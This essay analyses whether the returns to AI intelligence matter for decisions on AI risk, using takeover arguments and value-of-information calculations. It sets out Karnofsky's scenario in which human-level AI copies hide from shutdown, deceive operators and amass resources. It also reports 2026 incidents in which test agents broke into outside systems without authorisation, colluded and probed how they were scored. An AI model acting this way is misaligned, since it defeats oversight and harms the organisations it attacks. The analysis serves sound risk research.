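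The two essays are consistent because the limits don't apply equally to helpful and harmful projects. Clinical trials slow down a cure, but an attacker doesn't need to run them. Amodei writes that a well-behaved AI would not want to break laws or hurt people to get something done, so human institutions constrain it. They constrain a hostile AI only as far as people can enforce the rules. He also points out that a disease spreads by itself, whereas defenders have to organise detection, vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people. An attacker still faces slow experiments and missing data, usually while trying to stay hidden, so the limits reduce the danger, though not as much as they delay the benefits.

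Amodei is describing AI well above ordinary human ability, though. If returns diminish so steeply that AI never gets there, his argument doesn't apply.

### The argument that human-level AI is enough

Noahpinion, an economics blog, describes a conjecture by the AI researcher François Chollet that increasing intelligence is like making a ball rounder. Past some point the ball is nearly a perfect sphere, and further improvements are marginal. But Chollet adds that machines would keep other advantages over people, such as greater speed and perfect recall. Several writers have argued that advantages like these are enough to make AI dangerous, even if it never becomes more intelligent than people.

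Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) gives the fullest argument that advanced AI would be dangerous even if returns diminish steeply. It starts with an AI system that can do roughly the same intellectual work as a person working remotely from a computer, and assumes nothing about how much further AI could improve.

The next premise is that such a system is easy to copy. Training a model takes far more compute than running it, and the chips used for training are then available to run copies. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that one copy needs 10^14 operations a second. The compute used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year. That number of copies equals 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run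 more copies on each chip.

Karnofsky then assumes that the copies cooperate against people, because he wants to know whether they would win before asking why they would fight. If AI systems everywhere are on the same side, spreading them across many companies and governments doesn't protect people.

The last premise is that a population of this kind could defeat humanity. Karnofsky argues that the AI systems could avoid having their servers switched off by waiting until they were numerous and widely used. Meanwhile, they could acquire computers that nobody would think to switch off, by recruiting human allies or deceiving the companies that run them. They could then build up money, equipment and weapons. He asks readers to imagine hundreds of millions of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet, and says we ought to be worried about them.

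MrFailSauce objects that an AI system 50% smarter than a human might be worth about two humans, which would not be dangerous. He adds that people get most of their power from working in groups. But this second point seems to support Karnofsky, because the AI systems he describes would be a very large group.

*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more specific criticism. Its author doubts that anyone could manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year, or find broadly useful work for them outside certain sectors. The author still thinks a takeover is plausible and that Karnofsky's argument doesn't need so many copies.

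The weaker premise is that the copies would cooperate against people. Copies of one model might well behave alike, but that could mean most are loyal rather than hostile. In that case, people could use the loyal copies to watch the rest, and a million hostile copies would face 299 million others with the same abilities. The argument holds only if nearly all the copies turn against people, or if enough do so before anyone can organise the others.

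Karnofsky assumes nothing about the returns to intelligence above the human level, so steeply diminishing returns in that range can't refute his premises. His argument is good evidence that diminishing returns wouldn't guarantee safety, but it includes no estimate of how likely AI is to be hostile, so it can't be used to judge how great the danger would be. Amodei says the key question is whether AI systems would ever choose to take over, and he rejects both the view that they can't and the view that they inevitably will.

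### A thousandfold speed-up

Copies could also think faster than people. One LessWrong commenter argued that human-level AI running a thousand times as fast would do about a thousand years' worth of research in a year, at least in theoretical subjects. If so, a further intelligence explosion would make little difference to the risk.

The commenter explained how a thousandfold speed-up could arise. A person does perhaps 30 hours of intensive work a week, and a machine can work all 168, which is 5.6 times as many. To reach a thousand, the machine must also work about 180 times as fast as a person does during those hours. On the commenter's assumptions, this requires a model that writes 240 tokens, or about 180 words, per second. Models at the time wrote 20 to 100 tokens per second, which would make the total speed-up, including the longer hours, about 80 to 400 times. Amodei's own estimate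 is 10 to 100 times human speed.

Another participant replied that one researcher working a thousand times as fast would be more like a thousand researchers than a visitor from the year 3000. Speeding up thought would also leave something else, probably experiments, as the main source of delay. If 1% of a project's time is waiting that nobody can shorten, speeding up the rest a thousandfold makes the whole project 91 times as fast. If waiting takes up 10%, the project goes about ten times as fast, and if it takes up half, only about twice as fast.

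The commenter accepted that a large population of fast AI systems would be needed, and the critic agreed that AI could threaten human survival without an intelligence explosion. They still disagree about which harmful projects involve little waiting. Writing software to break into computers may be one, though building an army of robots is certainly not.

### The cost of running the copies

Steeply diminishing returns could still undermine the argument by making human-level AI expensive to run. If most further gains have to come from running models for longer on each task, as Ord expects, each copy costs more to run. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), he calculates that if each copy needs 100 times as much compute, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. The technical report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* reaches the same conclusion.

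A hundredfold increase in compute per copy would reduce Karnofsky's estimate to about 3 million copies, which is still more than all the active and reserve members of the US armed forces. A ten-thousandfold increase would reduce it to 30,000, about as many people as work for a large company. An increase that large isn't absurd, since Ord mentions that o3 used about ten thousand times more compute on one test than OpenAI's smallest reasoning model did.

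The price of human-level systems matters as much as their number. Ord points out that the first ones might cost more than the people they could replace. Nobody would then make money by running millions of them, and the copies couldn't earn enough to fund more copies. Researchers could study the systems and show them to political leaders before they had much effect on society. In Yudkowsky's more extreme fizzle scenario, human workers stay cheaper and additional copies add hardly anything.

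This is probably the best objection to the claim that human-level AI is enough, because it uses steeply diminishing returns to challenge a premise the argument needs. But high costs may not last. At the published rates of software progress, costs would fall a hundredfold in roughly two to eleven years.

Developers may also be able to use training to make expensive AI cheaper to run. Ord describes how DeepMind did this with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The program searched through thousands of possible continuations to find a good move, and DeepMind then trained it to predict the result of that search. This improved the moves it chose without searching, so DeepMind could add the search again and repeat the process. It is uncertain whether this works as well for tasks with no clear winner. If it does, human-level AI could be expensive for only a short time.

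### Years at human level

AI might also stay near human level for a long time before going beyond it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, argues in *The Problem* that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists, partly because developers can change an AI system more easily than biology can enlarge the human brain. This argument is weakest if returns diminish steeply, since a larger system would then be only slightly better.

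Critics on LessWrong objected that the essay left out what several years of human-level AI would do to the world. They argued that everyone would see that AI was extremely important, and that researchers could study real cases of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. Researchers could also use human-level AI, which they could probably control, to do safety research and guard against stronger systems. One critic thought that a three-year period like this would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

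A defender of the essay answered with a story about a city that raises a dragon. People learn something by looking after the dragon while it is small, but they still need to have everything right the first time it is strong enough to beat the army. The critics' figure is also a personal judgement, and it depends on people using the time well and on human-level AI being honest enough to help.

There is a more basic tension between this reply and Karnofsky's argument. If human-level AI is dangerous by itself, a longer period at that level means longer exposure. If, for illustration, it carried a 1% chance of catastrophe each year, the total risk would be about 3% over three years and about 18% over twenty. Steeply diminishing returns reduce the danger from superhuman AI and allow more time to prepare for it, but they prolong whatever danger comes from human-level AI. The value of the extra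 preparation time depends on how a planner would use it.

### The intrusions of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents taking cybersecurity tests had broken into the real computer systems of outside organisations without authorisation. In OpenAI's case, many agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages and worked on the attack together.

None of these agents far exceeded people in nearly all fields, so AI can cause real harm that nobody ordered without being superhuman in that sense. The incidents contradict Yarvin's claim in its unqualified form. They also give some support to Karnofsky's premise about cooperation, which he had to stipulate in 2022.

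These incidents are much weaker evidence about catastrophe. The agents were taking tests of their ability to attack computers, and in OpenAI's case they seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, which is different from seeking power. The companies discovered what had happened and intervened, whereas Karnofsky's scenario requires AI systems that can hide for a long time or survive an attempt to shut them down. The agents also didn't have to produce anything in the physical world. The incidents would have been possible whether the returns parameter was 0.7 or 1.5, so they don't help us estimate it either.

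### Which dangers depend on the returns

Amodei sorts the risks by who or what causes the harm: AI systems acting on their own, people using AI for destruction, people using it to seize power, economic disruption, and indirect effects of rapid change. A single category can include one danger that needs only human-level AI and another that needs AI far beyond that level, so the categories don't show which dangers would remain if returns diminish steeply. The table therefore uses narrower categories.

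| Danger | What it requires | Dependence on returns above human level |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised break-ins by AI agents | Skills that agents had in 2026 | Very weak |
| Help for terrorists and criminals | Existing expert knowledge | Weak |
| Mass surveillance and repression | Human-level judgement at low cost | Weak |
| Mass unemployment | AI that costs less than human workers | Weak to moderate |
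| Takeover by many human-level AI systems | Cheap copies that cooperate and avoid shutdown | Moderate |
| Domination by one country or company | Much faster research than rivals | Strong |
| Takeover by a single superhuman system | Large gains in power above human level | Very strong |

Terrorists are dangerous mainly when they can get expert help, and AI could provide that help using knowledge human experts already have. Amodei worries that AI could patiently guide an ordinary person through work that now takes years of training. He reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's tests suggested models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. The best counterargument he knows is that few people who want to kill at random would persist with a project lasting months. That objection is about motives, so it is equally strong however steeply returns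 diminish. Steeply diminishing returns would help only against weapons that no human expert knows how to make.

Repression depends more on having many obedient workers than on genius. Amodei notes that dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that some people refuse. AI systems with no more insight than a human police officer could read everyone's messages and pick out dissenters. The cost of running these systems matters for repression, as it does for unemployment, since employers have little reason to replace workers with something more expensive. Unemployment depends a bit more on the returns to cognitive investment than repression does, because AI that stopped just short of human ability would leave people the hardest parts of many jobs.

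A takeover by many human-level systems belongs in the middle of the table because it depends on running costs. It doesn't require superhuman intelligence, but if returns diminish so steeply that only a few thousand copies are affordable, the attackers lose their main advantage, which is their numbers.

Whether one country could dominate the rest depends on the size of its lead. If AI doesn't speed up research, a six-month lead puts a country six months ahead in technology, which its rivals can tolerate. If AI makes research 100 times as fast, the same lead puts it 50 years ahead. Amodei's limits reduce this advantage, because a country has to manufacture new weapons as well as design them, but a large enough lead could still be decisive.

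Yarvin's argument is strongest against the scenario of a single superhuman system. To outwit all of humanity, a lone AI would have to be far more powerful than any person or group. If the power gained from intelligence levels off just above the cleverest humans, no such system is possible.

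## When can a disputed assumption be left out of a decision?

Steeply diminishing returns would remove some dangers and leave others much as they are. Even so, a government or funder may have no reason to act differently, because the same response can be best for a large danger and a smaller one. An assumption is irrelevant to a decision if the same action is best at every plausible value of the assumption, and decision-relevant otherwise.

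This test applies to one choice at a time. Someone who would carry an umbrella at either a 60% or a 90% chance of rain doesn't need to know which is right, but might need to know before planning a garden wedding. So even if human-level AI would be dangerous enough by itself to warrant a response, each possible response needs its own test.

The test also assumes that the choice doesn't affect which value is true. A student who decides not to study because it would be a waste of time whether she passes or fails ignores the effect of studying on the result. No funder can change how hard it is to find better algorithms, but a government that limits the supply of chips may affect whether AI research accelerates, so it has to compare its options using the probability of acceleration under each one.

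### A worked example

Suppose a funder of AI safety research can spend its whole budget now or save it for ten years. If the returns to reinvestment are high, takeoff will be over before the savings can help. If they are low, the money does more good later, when researchers know more about the problems they face. The payoffs below are invented and measure how much good the budget does.

| Action | High returns | Low returns | Average at even odds |
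|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Save | 0 | 8 | 4 |

The returns matter to this decision because acting now is best if they are high and saving is best if they are low. A funder who thinks the two cases equally likely should act now, which has an expected payoff of 7, compared with 4 for saving.

If the funder could learn the truth first, it would act now when returns were high and get 10, and save when they were low and get 8. That averages 9, or 2 more than it can expect without the information. This gain is the value of perfect information:

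value of perfect information = (expected payoff when choosing after learning the truth) − (best expected payoff when choosing now)

In symbols, if *U*(*a*, *s*) is the payoff of action *a* when the truth is *s*, the value of learning the truth is E[max *U*(*a*, *s*)] − max E[*U*(*a*, *s*)], where E is the average over possible truths and max is the highest value across actions. In the first term the funder chooses after learning the truth, and in the second it chooses before. For a single decision-maker, the value can't be negative, because the funder can always ignore what it learns. No real study of the returns could be worth more than this value for this choice.

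The funder should act now unless they think high returns are less than about 29% likely, in which case they should save. (If *p* is that probability, the expected value is 4 + 6*p* for acting now and 8 − 8*p* for saving, and the two are equal when *p* is 4/14.) Two advisers who put the chance at 35% and 90% should both recommend acting now, despite their large disagreement about the future. A third who puts it at 25% should recommend saving, even though that estimate is much closer to the first adviser's.

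The outlook can also get worse without affecting this choice, which depends only on the difference between the actions' payoffs. Suppose high returns bring a disaster that takes 100 points off both payoffs in that column, so that acting now scores −90 and saving scores −100. The funder should still act now at even odds, the threshold is still 29%, and the information is still worth 2.

### Adding a robust policy

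The funder might have a third option: spending the money on training researchers who could work on urgent problems if takeoff came quickly and on longer-term ones if it didn't. If this option is worth 9 when returns are high and 8 when they are low, its average of 8.5 beats acting now, and the value of perfect information falls from 2 to 0.5.

Strictly speaking, the returns still matter to the decision, because a funder who was certain they were high would act now and get 10 instead of 9. But the funder loses little by never finding out. A third option that gave 10 if the returns were high and 8 if they were low would make them irrelevant. Few real policies do that well in both cases, and finding good ones is harder than comparing invented numbers.

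*A Bayesian Approach to Sensitivity Analysis* (Felli and Hazen, 1999) recommends measuring a decision's sensitivity this way. It points out that the value of perfect information equals the chance that the truth would change the choice, multiplied by the average loss from not changing it. With two options, there is a 50% chance of learning that returns are low and switching to saving, which gains 4 points, so the value is 2. With the third option, there is a 50% chance of learning that returns are high and switching to acting now, which gains 1 point, so the value is 0.5. The choice is equally likely to change in both cases, but the information is worth four times as much without the third option.

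In *Sensitivity Analysis and the Expected Value of Perfect Information* (1998), Felli and Hazen argued that counting only how often the choice would change can greatly exaggerate how sensitive a decision is to an assumption, because the change in payoff is often small.

Their 1999 paper reanalyzes other researchers' comparison of treatments for a throat cancer. Those researchers had found that surgery followed by radiation was best, with an expected gain of 108 quality-adjusted weeks of life, and judged the choice to be sensitive to five uncertain quantities, such as the risk of dying in surgery. Felli and Hazen calculated that perfect knowledge of any one of the five would add less than about 1.3 weeks. The most valuable single quantity to learn was the chance of disease-free survival after radiation alone, which the original researchers hadn't listed as sensitive. Knowing all the uncertain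 quantities at once would add about six weeks.

These figures depend on the probabilities that Felli and Hazen assigned to each quantity. Felli and Hazen let the decision-maker judge how many weeks would be significant. Anyone who claims that the returns to cognitive investment don't matter has to make a similar judgement about how small a loss must be to ignore it.

### Yudkowsky's choice of policy

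Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to his own plans in his 2013 report. His policy was to build what he called Friendly AI, whose goals are good for people even when it is much more intelligent than they are. He considered how this policy would fare if a superior intelligence found powers that nobody had foreseen, much as people in the nineteenth century didn't foresee molecular nanotechnology.

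He thought such surprises would mostly increase the returns to intelligence. Unknown facts about physics might offer terrible opportunities as well as wonderful ones, but an intelligent system would use only the wonderful ones. He drew three lessons: an intelligence explosion might go faster than he expected, people can't reliably set limits on what something smarter than them can do, and they probably get only one chance to build it well. He already believed all three, so he drew little new advice from the possibility of unforeseen powers.

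This was partly deliberate, as Yudkowsky wrote that he had picked his proposal "so as not to be highly sensitive to that estimate", meaning the estimate of how far a superior intelligence's powers might extend. By contrast, a laboratory that plans to confine a superhuman AI to one building by blocking every escape route its engineers can think of will succeed only if they have thought of every route. A policy of giving the AI good goals doesn't depend on a complete list of escape routes.

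His claim concerns only the top of the power curve, not the returns in general, and "not highly sensitive" is weaker than "irrelevant". He also thought that giving an AI good goals would be very difficult. If a superior intelligence's powers turned out to be modest, confinement might be safe enough and much easier, in which case the laboratory would have been right to choose it. Friendly AI would then be acceptable whether those powers were modest or great, but the best choice only if they were great. To pass the strict test, it would have to be the best choice in both cases.

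Yudkowsky was himself uneasy about appealing to unknown powers, because the argument seems impossible to refute, and he noted that an argument nobody could ever defeat isn't sensitive to reality. He didn't know how people in a world without such powers could find that out and plan accordingly. He was tempted to reply that this wasn't his concern, since his own policy didn't depend on it, but he thought that would be unfair to people whose policies did.

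### The questions Yudkowsky wanted answered

Later in the report, Yudkowsky writes that new information has expected value only if it might change a policy. He therefore expects little personal benefit from a formal model that confirms an intelligence explosion, which he already thinks very likely. But he says a model that showed he was wrong would be extremely valuable, because it would change his policy drastically.

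He also listed questions about the returns that he thought did bear on policy. This table shows some of them, with his view of whether anyone could answer them.

| Question | What the answer would affect | Chance of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Could AI below human level set off an explosion? | How early to worry | Reasonable |
| How steep is self-improvement near human level? | Whether the world would have time to react | Reasonable |
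| Is early growth smooth or jerky? | How much to worry about promising systems that are growing slowly | Reasonable |
| Are smarter researchers worth more than a thousand times as much computing power? | What careful projects need most | Low |
| How long until advanced AI arrives? | Planning of nearly every kind | Low |

The report includes a policy chosen so that it would not depend on one estimate, but also says that the shape of the reinvestment curve matters for other policies. These positions are consistent because they concern different choices. Building Friendly AI might be right however far a superintelligence's powers extend, but a plan to wait for public alarm before passing laws is useless if there is no time between the alarm and the intelligence explosion.

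By 2026 there was a partial answer to whether people would have time to react to advances in AI. Human researchers did most of the work to bring AI to its present level, over several years, and governments and the public noticed. In 2013 Yudkowsky had to allow for the possibility that an obscure system would reach this level by improving itself before most people knew it existed. How steeply AI capabilities will rise from here is still unknown.

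### When confidence makes evidence look worthless

Yudkowsky was already confident in his view, so he expected little from a model that confirmed it. The same arithmetic applies to anyone who is confident, justifiably or not. The next table shows how the value of perfect information in the funder's example changes with the funder's opinion.

| Funder's probability of high returns | Value of information with two options | Value with the robust policy added |
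|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 99% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With two options, information is worth most near 29%, where the funder is least sure what to do, rather than at 50%, where the funder is least sure about the returns. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* finds that this pattern is common, with the value of information generally rising to a peak and then falling as the details of a decision change. *Methods to Quantify the Importance of Parameters for Model Updating* gives much the same explanation for medical models. Information about a quantity tends to be worth more when people are more uncertain about it, when it affects the payoff more, and when they are less sure which choice is best.

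Suppose the funder is 95% confident of high returns when the evidence supports only 50%. It will value learning the truth at 0.2 when it is really worth 2, so it may refuse to pay for a study well worth its price. The low figure mostly reflects the funder's opinion, though it can be mistaken for a finding about the decision. Adding the robust policy doesn't help this funder, because at 95% confidence it would still act now.

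Measurements of the returns parameter *r* don't justify that much confidence. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1, and the evidence from inside AI companies doesn't settle the question. People can have other grounds for a firm opinion, and Yudkowsky based his largely on human evolution. But someone who says that measuring *r* would be pointless because the answer is already clear is making a claim about the returns. Critics can dispute that claim, and it doesn't show that decisions are independent of the returns.

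A confident person may also fail to change course after learning new information. In a footnote, Yudkowsky admitted that if a trustworthy-looking model ruled out an intelligence explosion, he would probably expect to find a problem with it. He said he would try not to demand more from such a model than from one he agreed with. The formula assumes that such efforts always succeed, because in it the funder takes the best action for each truth it might learn.

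### Different people, different answers

A policy can be a good choice for one decision-maker whatever the returns to cognitive investment are, but a risky choice for another. For example, a rule might require an AI company to spend three months checking each new model before using it for research. In those three months, a rival that skips the check would become about 1.2 times as efficient if software efficiency doubles every year, and eight times as efficient if it doubles every month. A company that adopts the rule alone therefore needs to know how fast progress will be, which depends on the returns.

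If a government can impose the check on every company, no company falls behind another by complying. The government might then reasonably require the check whatever the returns are, at least if foreign rivals are far behind. Yudkowsky thought that a careful project, which made its AI prove that each change to itself was safe, would be at a significant disadvantage against less careful projects, even with better hardware or researchers.

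The rule that information can't hurt can also fail when a decision-maker has rivals. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* explains that each decision-maker's environment includes competitors, who may behave differently after someone investigates another part of it. Suppose two AI companies each get 6 points if both are cautious and 3 if both race, and that proof of high returns would tempt each to race first. If the proof were published, both would race and each would end up 3 points worse off. Either company could disregard the proof itself, but it would still have to consider how its rival would react.

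The funder's calculation therefore can't simply be copied for an AI race, where what each company learns affects what the others do. Knowing could still be better than ignorance, since the same proof might persuade both companies to accept a binding agreement.

### The same direction but a different scale

People can agree on what to do whatever the returns to cognitive investment are, and still disagree about how much of it to do. Suppose that spending *x* million dollars on safety research does *V* × √*x* million dollars' worth of good, where *V* is 8 if returns are high and 4 if they are low. The best amount to spend is (*V*/2)² million dollars, which is $16 million if returns are high and $4 million if they are low.

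The returns to cognitive investment don't affect whether to fund safety research, because the answer is yes in both cases. They do affect how much to spend, since the best budget in one case is four times the best budget in the other. If the two cases are equally likely, a funder who doesn't know which one holds should spend $9 million, which on average does $9 million more good than it costs. A funder who knew would average $10 million, so the information is worth $1 million. Whether the returns can be left out of the decision therefore depends on whether funding safety research at different levels counts as one action or as many.

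A disputed assumption can also change what a policy involves. Yudkowsky wanted careful AI projects to stay ahead of careless ones whether better algorithms or better hardware gives the larger advantage. But he noted that careful projects most need the smartest researchers if algorithms do, and computing power if hardware does. A donor who treated "support careful projects" as the same policy in both cases could easily fund the wrong resource.

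### Facts nobody can learn in time

A fact can matter greatly to a decision even if no study could reveal it. Yudkowsky's main example was the arrival date of human-level AI, which he thought would be extremely useful to know. But he expected a good model to show mainly that the date depends on many uncertain things. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated how much computing power would match a human brain, and supercomputers reached that level in 2008, several years earlier than he predicted, without producing human-level AI. Yudkowsky argued that size alone doesn't make a computer intelligent, because most of the problem is software. Even if only hardware mattered, he added, the amount required would be far more uncertain than the growth of computing power.

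The funder faces the same difficulty on a small scale. If nobody can find out whether returns are high, paying for an answer is not an option, but the funder still has to decide whether the chance that they are high is above 29%, and a wrong judgement can lose it several points.

Imperfect evidence is worth less than the formula gives, and sometimes nothing. Suppose the funder has even odds and its original two options, and a study of the returns is right 80% of the time. If the study finds low returns, the funder's probability of high returns falls to 20%, so it switches to saving. This study is worth 0.6, compared with 2 for one that is always right. If the study is right only 70% of the time, the same finding lowers the probability only to 30%, so the funder acts now whatever the result, and the study is worth nothing for this choice.

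Evidence about one part of the question can be worthless for the same reason. Suppose AI research will accelerate only if *r* is above 1 and labour can easily replace compute, and the funder gives each condition an independent 25% chance of being true. The chance that both are true is about 6%, so the funder saves. Learning that either one is true would raise that chance only to 25%, which isn't enough to change the choice, but learning whether both are true is worth about 0.6. The returns can therefore matter even when resolving any single unknown wouldn't change the decision.

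Evidence also has to arrive before a decision to affect it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI able to accelerate research would force people to make important decisions in rapid succession, many of them hard to reverse. If so, a laboratory that accurately measured the returns to cognitive investment during takeoff might still get the result too late to use it.

When nobody can know the answer, Yudkowsky recommended spreading probability over a wide range and preparing for several outcomes. He added that such ignorance counts against plans that need the truth to fall in a narrow range. Suppose takeoff could last anywhere from a day to a hundred years, with each tenfold range of lengths equally likely, and a plan works only if takeoff lasts between four months and three years. The chance of takeoff falling in that range is about one in five, even if a takeoff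 of about a year sounds sensible.

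## Which decisions depend on the returns?

The returns to cognitive investment matter differently to a researcher choosing a project, a donor choosing which future to plan for, and a government deciding whether to limit the supply of chips. The differences are easiest to see by comparing two clear cases. With high returns, *r* is well above 1, AI researchers need little extra compute, and takeoff lasts months. With low returns, *r* is below 1 or shortages hold research back, and takeoff lasts a decade or more.

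### When to do safety work

Researchers and funders in AI safety can choose how much work to do now and how much to leave until AI is more advanced. In an essay on takeoff speeds, Cotton-Barratt and Ord give two reasons why later work would be more productive in a slow takeoff. Nobody yet knows what form advanced AI will take, so some of today's research may prove useless, and researchers who could see the real system might be several times as effective. Public concern would also have time to grow, perhaps to the level of concern about climate change, and could bring in hundreds of times as much work as people had done before.

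Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend aiming today's technical safety research at a fast takeoff. An extra researcher adds most there, since few others will have worked on that case. Their conclusion differs from the apparent implication that safety work is urgent if takeoff will be fast and can wait if it will be slow.

Some invented numbers show how strong this argument is. Suppose that by the time safety work matters, the world will have done 100 researcher-years of it if takeoff is fast and 10,000 if takeoff is slow. Nobody knows how much work the problem needs, so suppose the requirement is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years. The chance that one extra researcher-year makes the difference is then about 0.1% in the fast case and 0.001% in the slow one. With these numbers, the researcher should prepare for a fast takeoff unless it is less than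 about 1% likely.

A reader of the essay asked whether its advice depends on how hard the safety problem is, and it does. If everyone knew that safety needed about 10,000 researcher-years, an extra researcher-year would be wasted in a fast takeoff but might be decisive in a slow one. Another participant answered that this should change the advice only modestly, because no existing argument about the difficulty is robust enough to support such precise knowledge.

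Shlegeris (2022) argues in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* that takeoff speed also changes which projects are useful. If takeoff is fast, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now. People who already worry about it will do most of the research, and they should simply try to solve the technical problem. If takeoff is slow, weaker systems will show many of the same faults first, and companies will work on those faults anyway. Someone worried about catastrophe should then predict which problems those companies will neglect.

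One of his examples is debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. He used to think that nobody but the inventors would have come up with such methods. Later he decided that companies would obviously try the simple versions, and that the inventors had mostly been working out how far those versions could go.

Shlegeris calls takeoff slow if AI is already a very big deal before it reaches general human ability. By that standard takeoff has been slow, since AI is already a large industry and its safety staff have had to deal with agents that broke into other organisations' computers. It is still uncertain how long those staff will have with systems well above human level. High returns would give them little time, which would favour starting early on faults that only such systems will show. Low returns would favour looking for faults that industry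 can already see but has little reason to fix.

Another reader objected that work on the technical problem is valuable now even if takeoff is certain to be slow. If takeoff lasts *N* years and the research takes *N* + 1, research that starts at takeoff will finish too late, however large *N* is. Adding people can't remove all the delay, because arguments take time to refine and every organisation with a supercomputer has to learn and apply the results. If someone could prove that present methods will never produce safe AI, the proof would be far more useful today than in ten years.

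Suppose the research takes 12 years however many people do it, and takeoff begins at the arrival date, five years from now. If takeoff lasts one year, researchers who start now finish six years after it ends, and those who wait for the arrival date finish eleven years after it ends. If takeoff lasts ten years, those who start now finish three years before it ends, and those who wait finish two years after. Starting now is better in both cases, and waiting is safe only if takeoff lasts longer than the research.

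Nobody knows whether 12 years is realistic. One participant pointed out that bias in AI systems came to be widely recognized as a problem in about five years. The objector replied that agreeing about a problem is much easier than solving it, and that the field still had nothing like the settled, legally binding rules for building bridges.

### How far to rely on AI to do the safety research

The 12 years might shrink if AI did the research. AI companies control most AI labour, though donors could buy some. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) explains why it could be a good purchase. Once an AI system can do a job, an employer can run as many equally skilled copies as it can pay for, without recruiting anyone. A slow takeoff makes it more likely that people will have human-level AI under control for long enough to use it this way.

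Forethought also thinks the most promising ways to prevent a takeover use weaker, trusted models to restrain stronger ones. The weaker models could monitor the stronger ones, help train them, secure important computer systems and contribute to safety research. These methods work less well if capabilities rise quickly.

In a fast takeoff, the AI doing safety research would improve as quickly as the AI doing everything else, but that would speed up only the work that people can hand over. Suppose a safety project consists of ten years of research, which AI can do 50 times as fast as people, and six months of checking that people must do themselves. The project takes 8.4 months. If AI becomes dangerous two years after the arrival date, there is plenty of time. If it becomes dangerous after five months, the project finishes too late, and making the AI researchers twice as fast shortens it only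 to 7.2 months.

Better preparation could still make the project fit. If people spent the years before the arrival date finding ways to do the checking in two months, the project would take 4.4 months. So if returns are high, money does the most good now, when it can pay for faster checks and for agreements about how much compute safety research will get. If returns are low, a company can sensibly leave much more of the research to AI, and a donor has a better reason to save.

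A low *r* doesn't guarantee enough time, though, because research could still speed up suddenly when AI takes it over. Anyone who plans to rely on AI labour needs to estimate that initial jump as well as *r*.

They also need AI that is capable enough to help and honest enough to trust. Some people doubt that this would ever be enough. One LessWrong participant, who disagrees, attributes to Yudkowsky the view that people would fail to work out how to control something far smarter than themselves even if they could use human-level AI for ten years. Anyone who holds that view shouldn't rely on AI labour, whatever the value of *r*. For everyone else, the returns affect how much of the work to leave until later.

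### Whether to concentrate on early arrival dates

Donors and researchers also have to choose which arrival date to plan for. Some people argue for concentrating on very early dates, because few others are preparing for them and the risk of an AI takeover would be higher. Forethought tests this argument by comparing scenarios in which AI research is fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

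In the 2027 case, one of today's leading American companies very probably develops advanced AI first, governments have hardly adopted AI, and better software drives a rapid takeoff. In the 2035 case, institutions have had years to get used to AI, and takeoff is probably slower. In the 2045 case, China is about as likely as the United States to be ahead, and takeoff is probably slower still.

Forethought uses *leverage* to mean how much good an effort does if a given date turns out to be right. For work against AI takeover, leverage is how much the work reduces the probability of takeover, multiplied by how well the future would go without one. Preventing an AI takeover therefore achieves less if a dictator then seizes control of the world.

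Two people at Forethought estimated that second factor by multiplying the probabilities that the world avoids extreme concentration of power, avoids other catastrophes, gives power to people with good enough values, and reasons and bargains well from there. For 2027, one of them multiplied 0.76, 0.97, 0.57 and 0.50 to get 0.21. The same person's estimates for 2035 and 2045 were 0.27 and 0.14, though the probabilities given for 2045 multiply to 0.16, which slightly narrows the gap with the earlier years. The other person's estimates for the three years were much lower, at 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043.

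The first person's figures are three to five times as high as the second's, but both rank 2035 first. If the three dates were equally likely, a researcher should concentrate on 2027 only if they could reduce takeover risk by sufficiently more in that case than in 2035. One estimate puts the threshold at 29% more and the other at 54% more.

Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately plausibly meet this condition. It is less convinced that donors do, since it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in so short a time. It tentatively recommends the latest date for people who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover, because a takeover is least likely to ruin their work then. It calls the note rough and says that estimates made on a different day could easily have put 2027 first.

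The returns matter because of the assumption that a later arrival means a slower takeoff. Forethought gives two reasons for this assumption. First, if each improvement in AI is hard to make, AI arrives later and progresses more slowly afterwards. Second, AI is likely to automate software, the fastest feedback loop, before the slower loops of designing and making chips.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* describes the opposite pattern, in which an early arrival of AGI makes a slow takeoff more likely. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human ability across most tasks.) This is part of an argument, associated with OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, for giving up time before takeoff to gain time during it, on the grounds that time during takeoff is more valuable. An early arrival might slow takeoff because, as Kokotajlo points out,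 a later one allows more compute to accumulate. Both patterns could be partly right, because weak returns would slow takeoff and a large stock of chips would speed it up.

If donors learned that takeoff would be fast on any date, they would lose one reason to plan for 2035, the chance to hire AI researchers for an extended period. Their other reasons would remain, including the growth of the effective altruism movement, which funds much AI safety work. Forethought estimates that the movement has grown by 10% to 25% a year. Eight more years at that rate would multiply its resources by 2.1 to 6, whatever the value of *r*.

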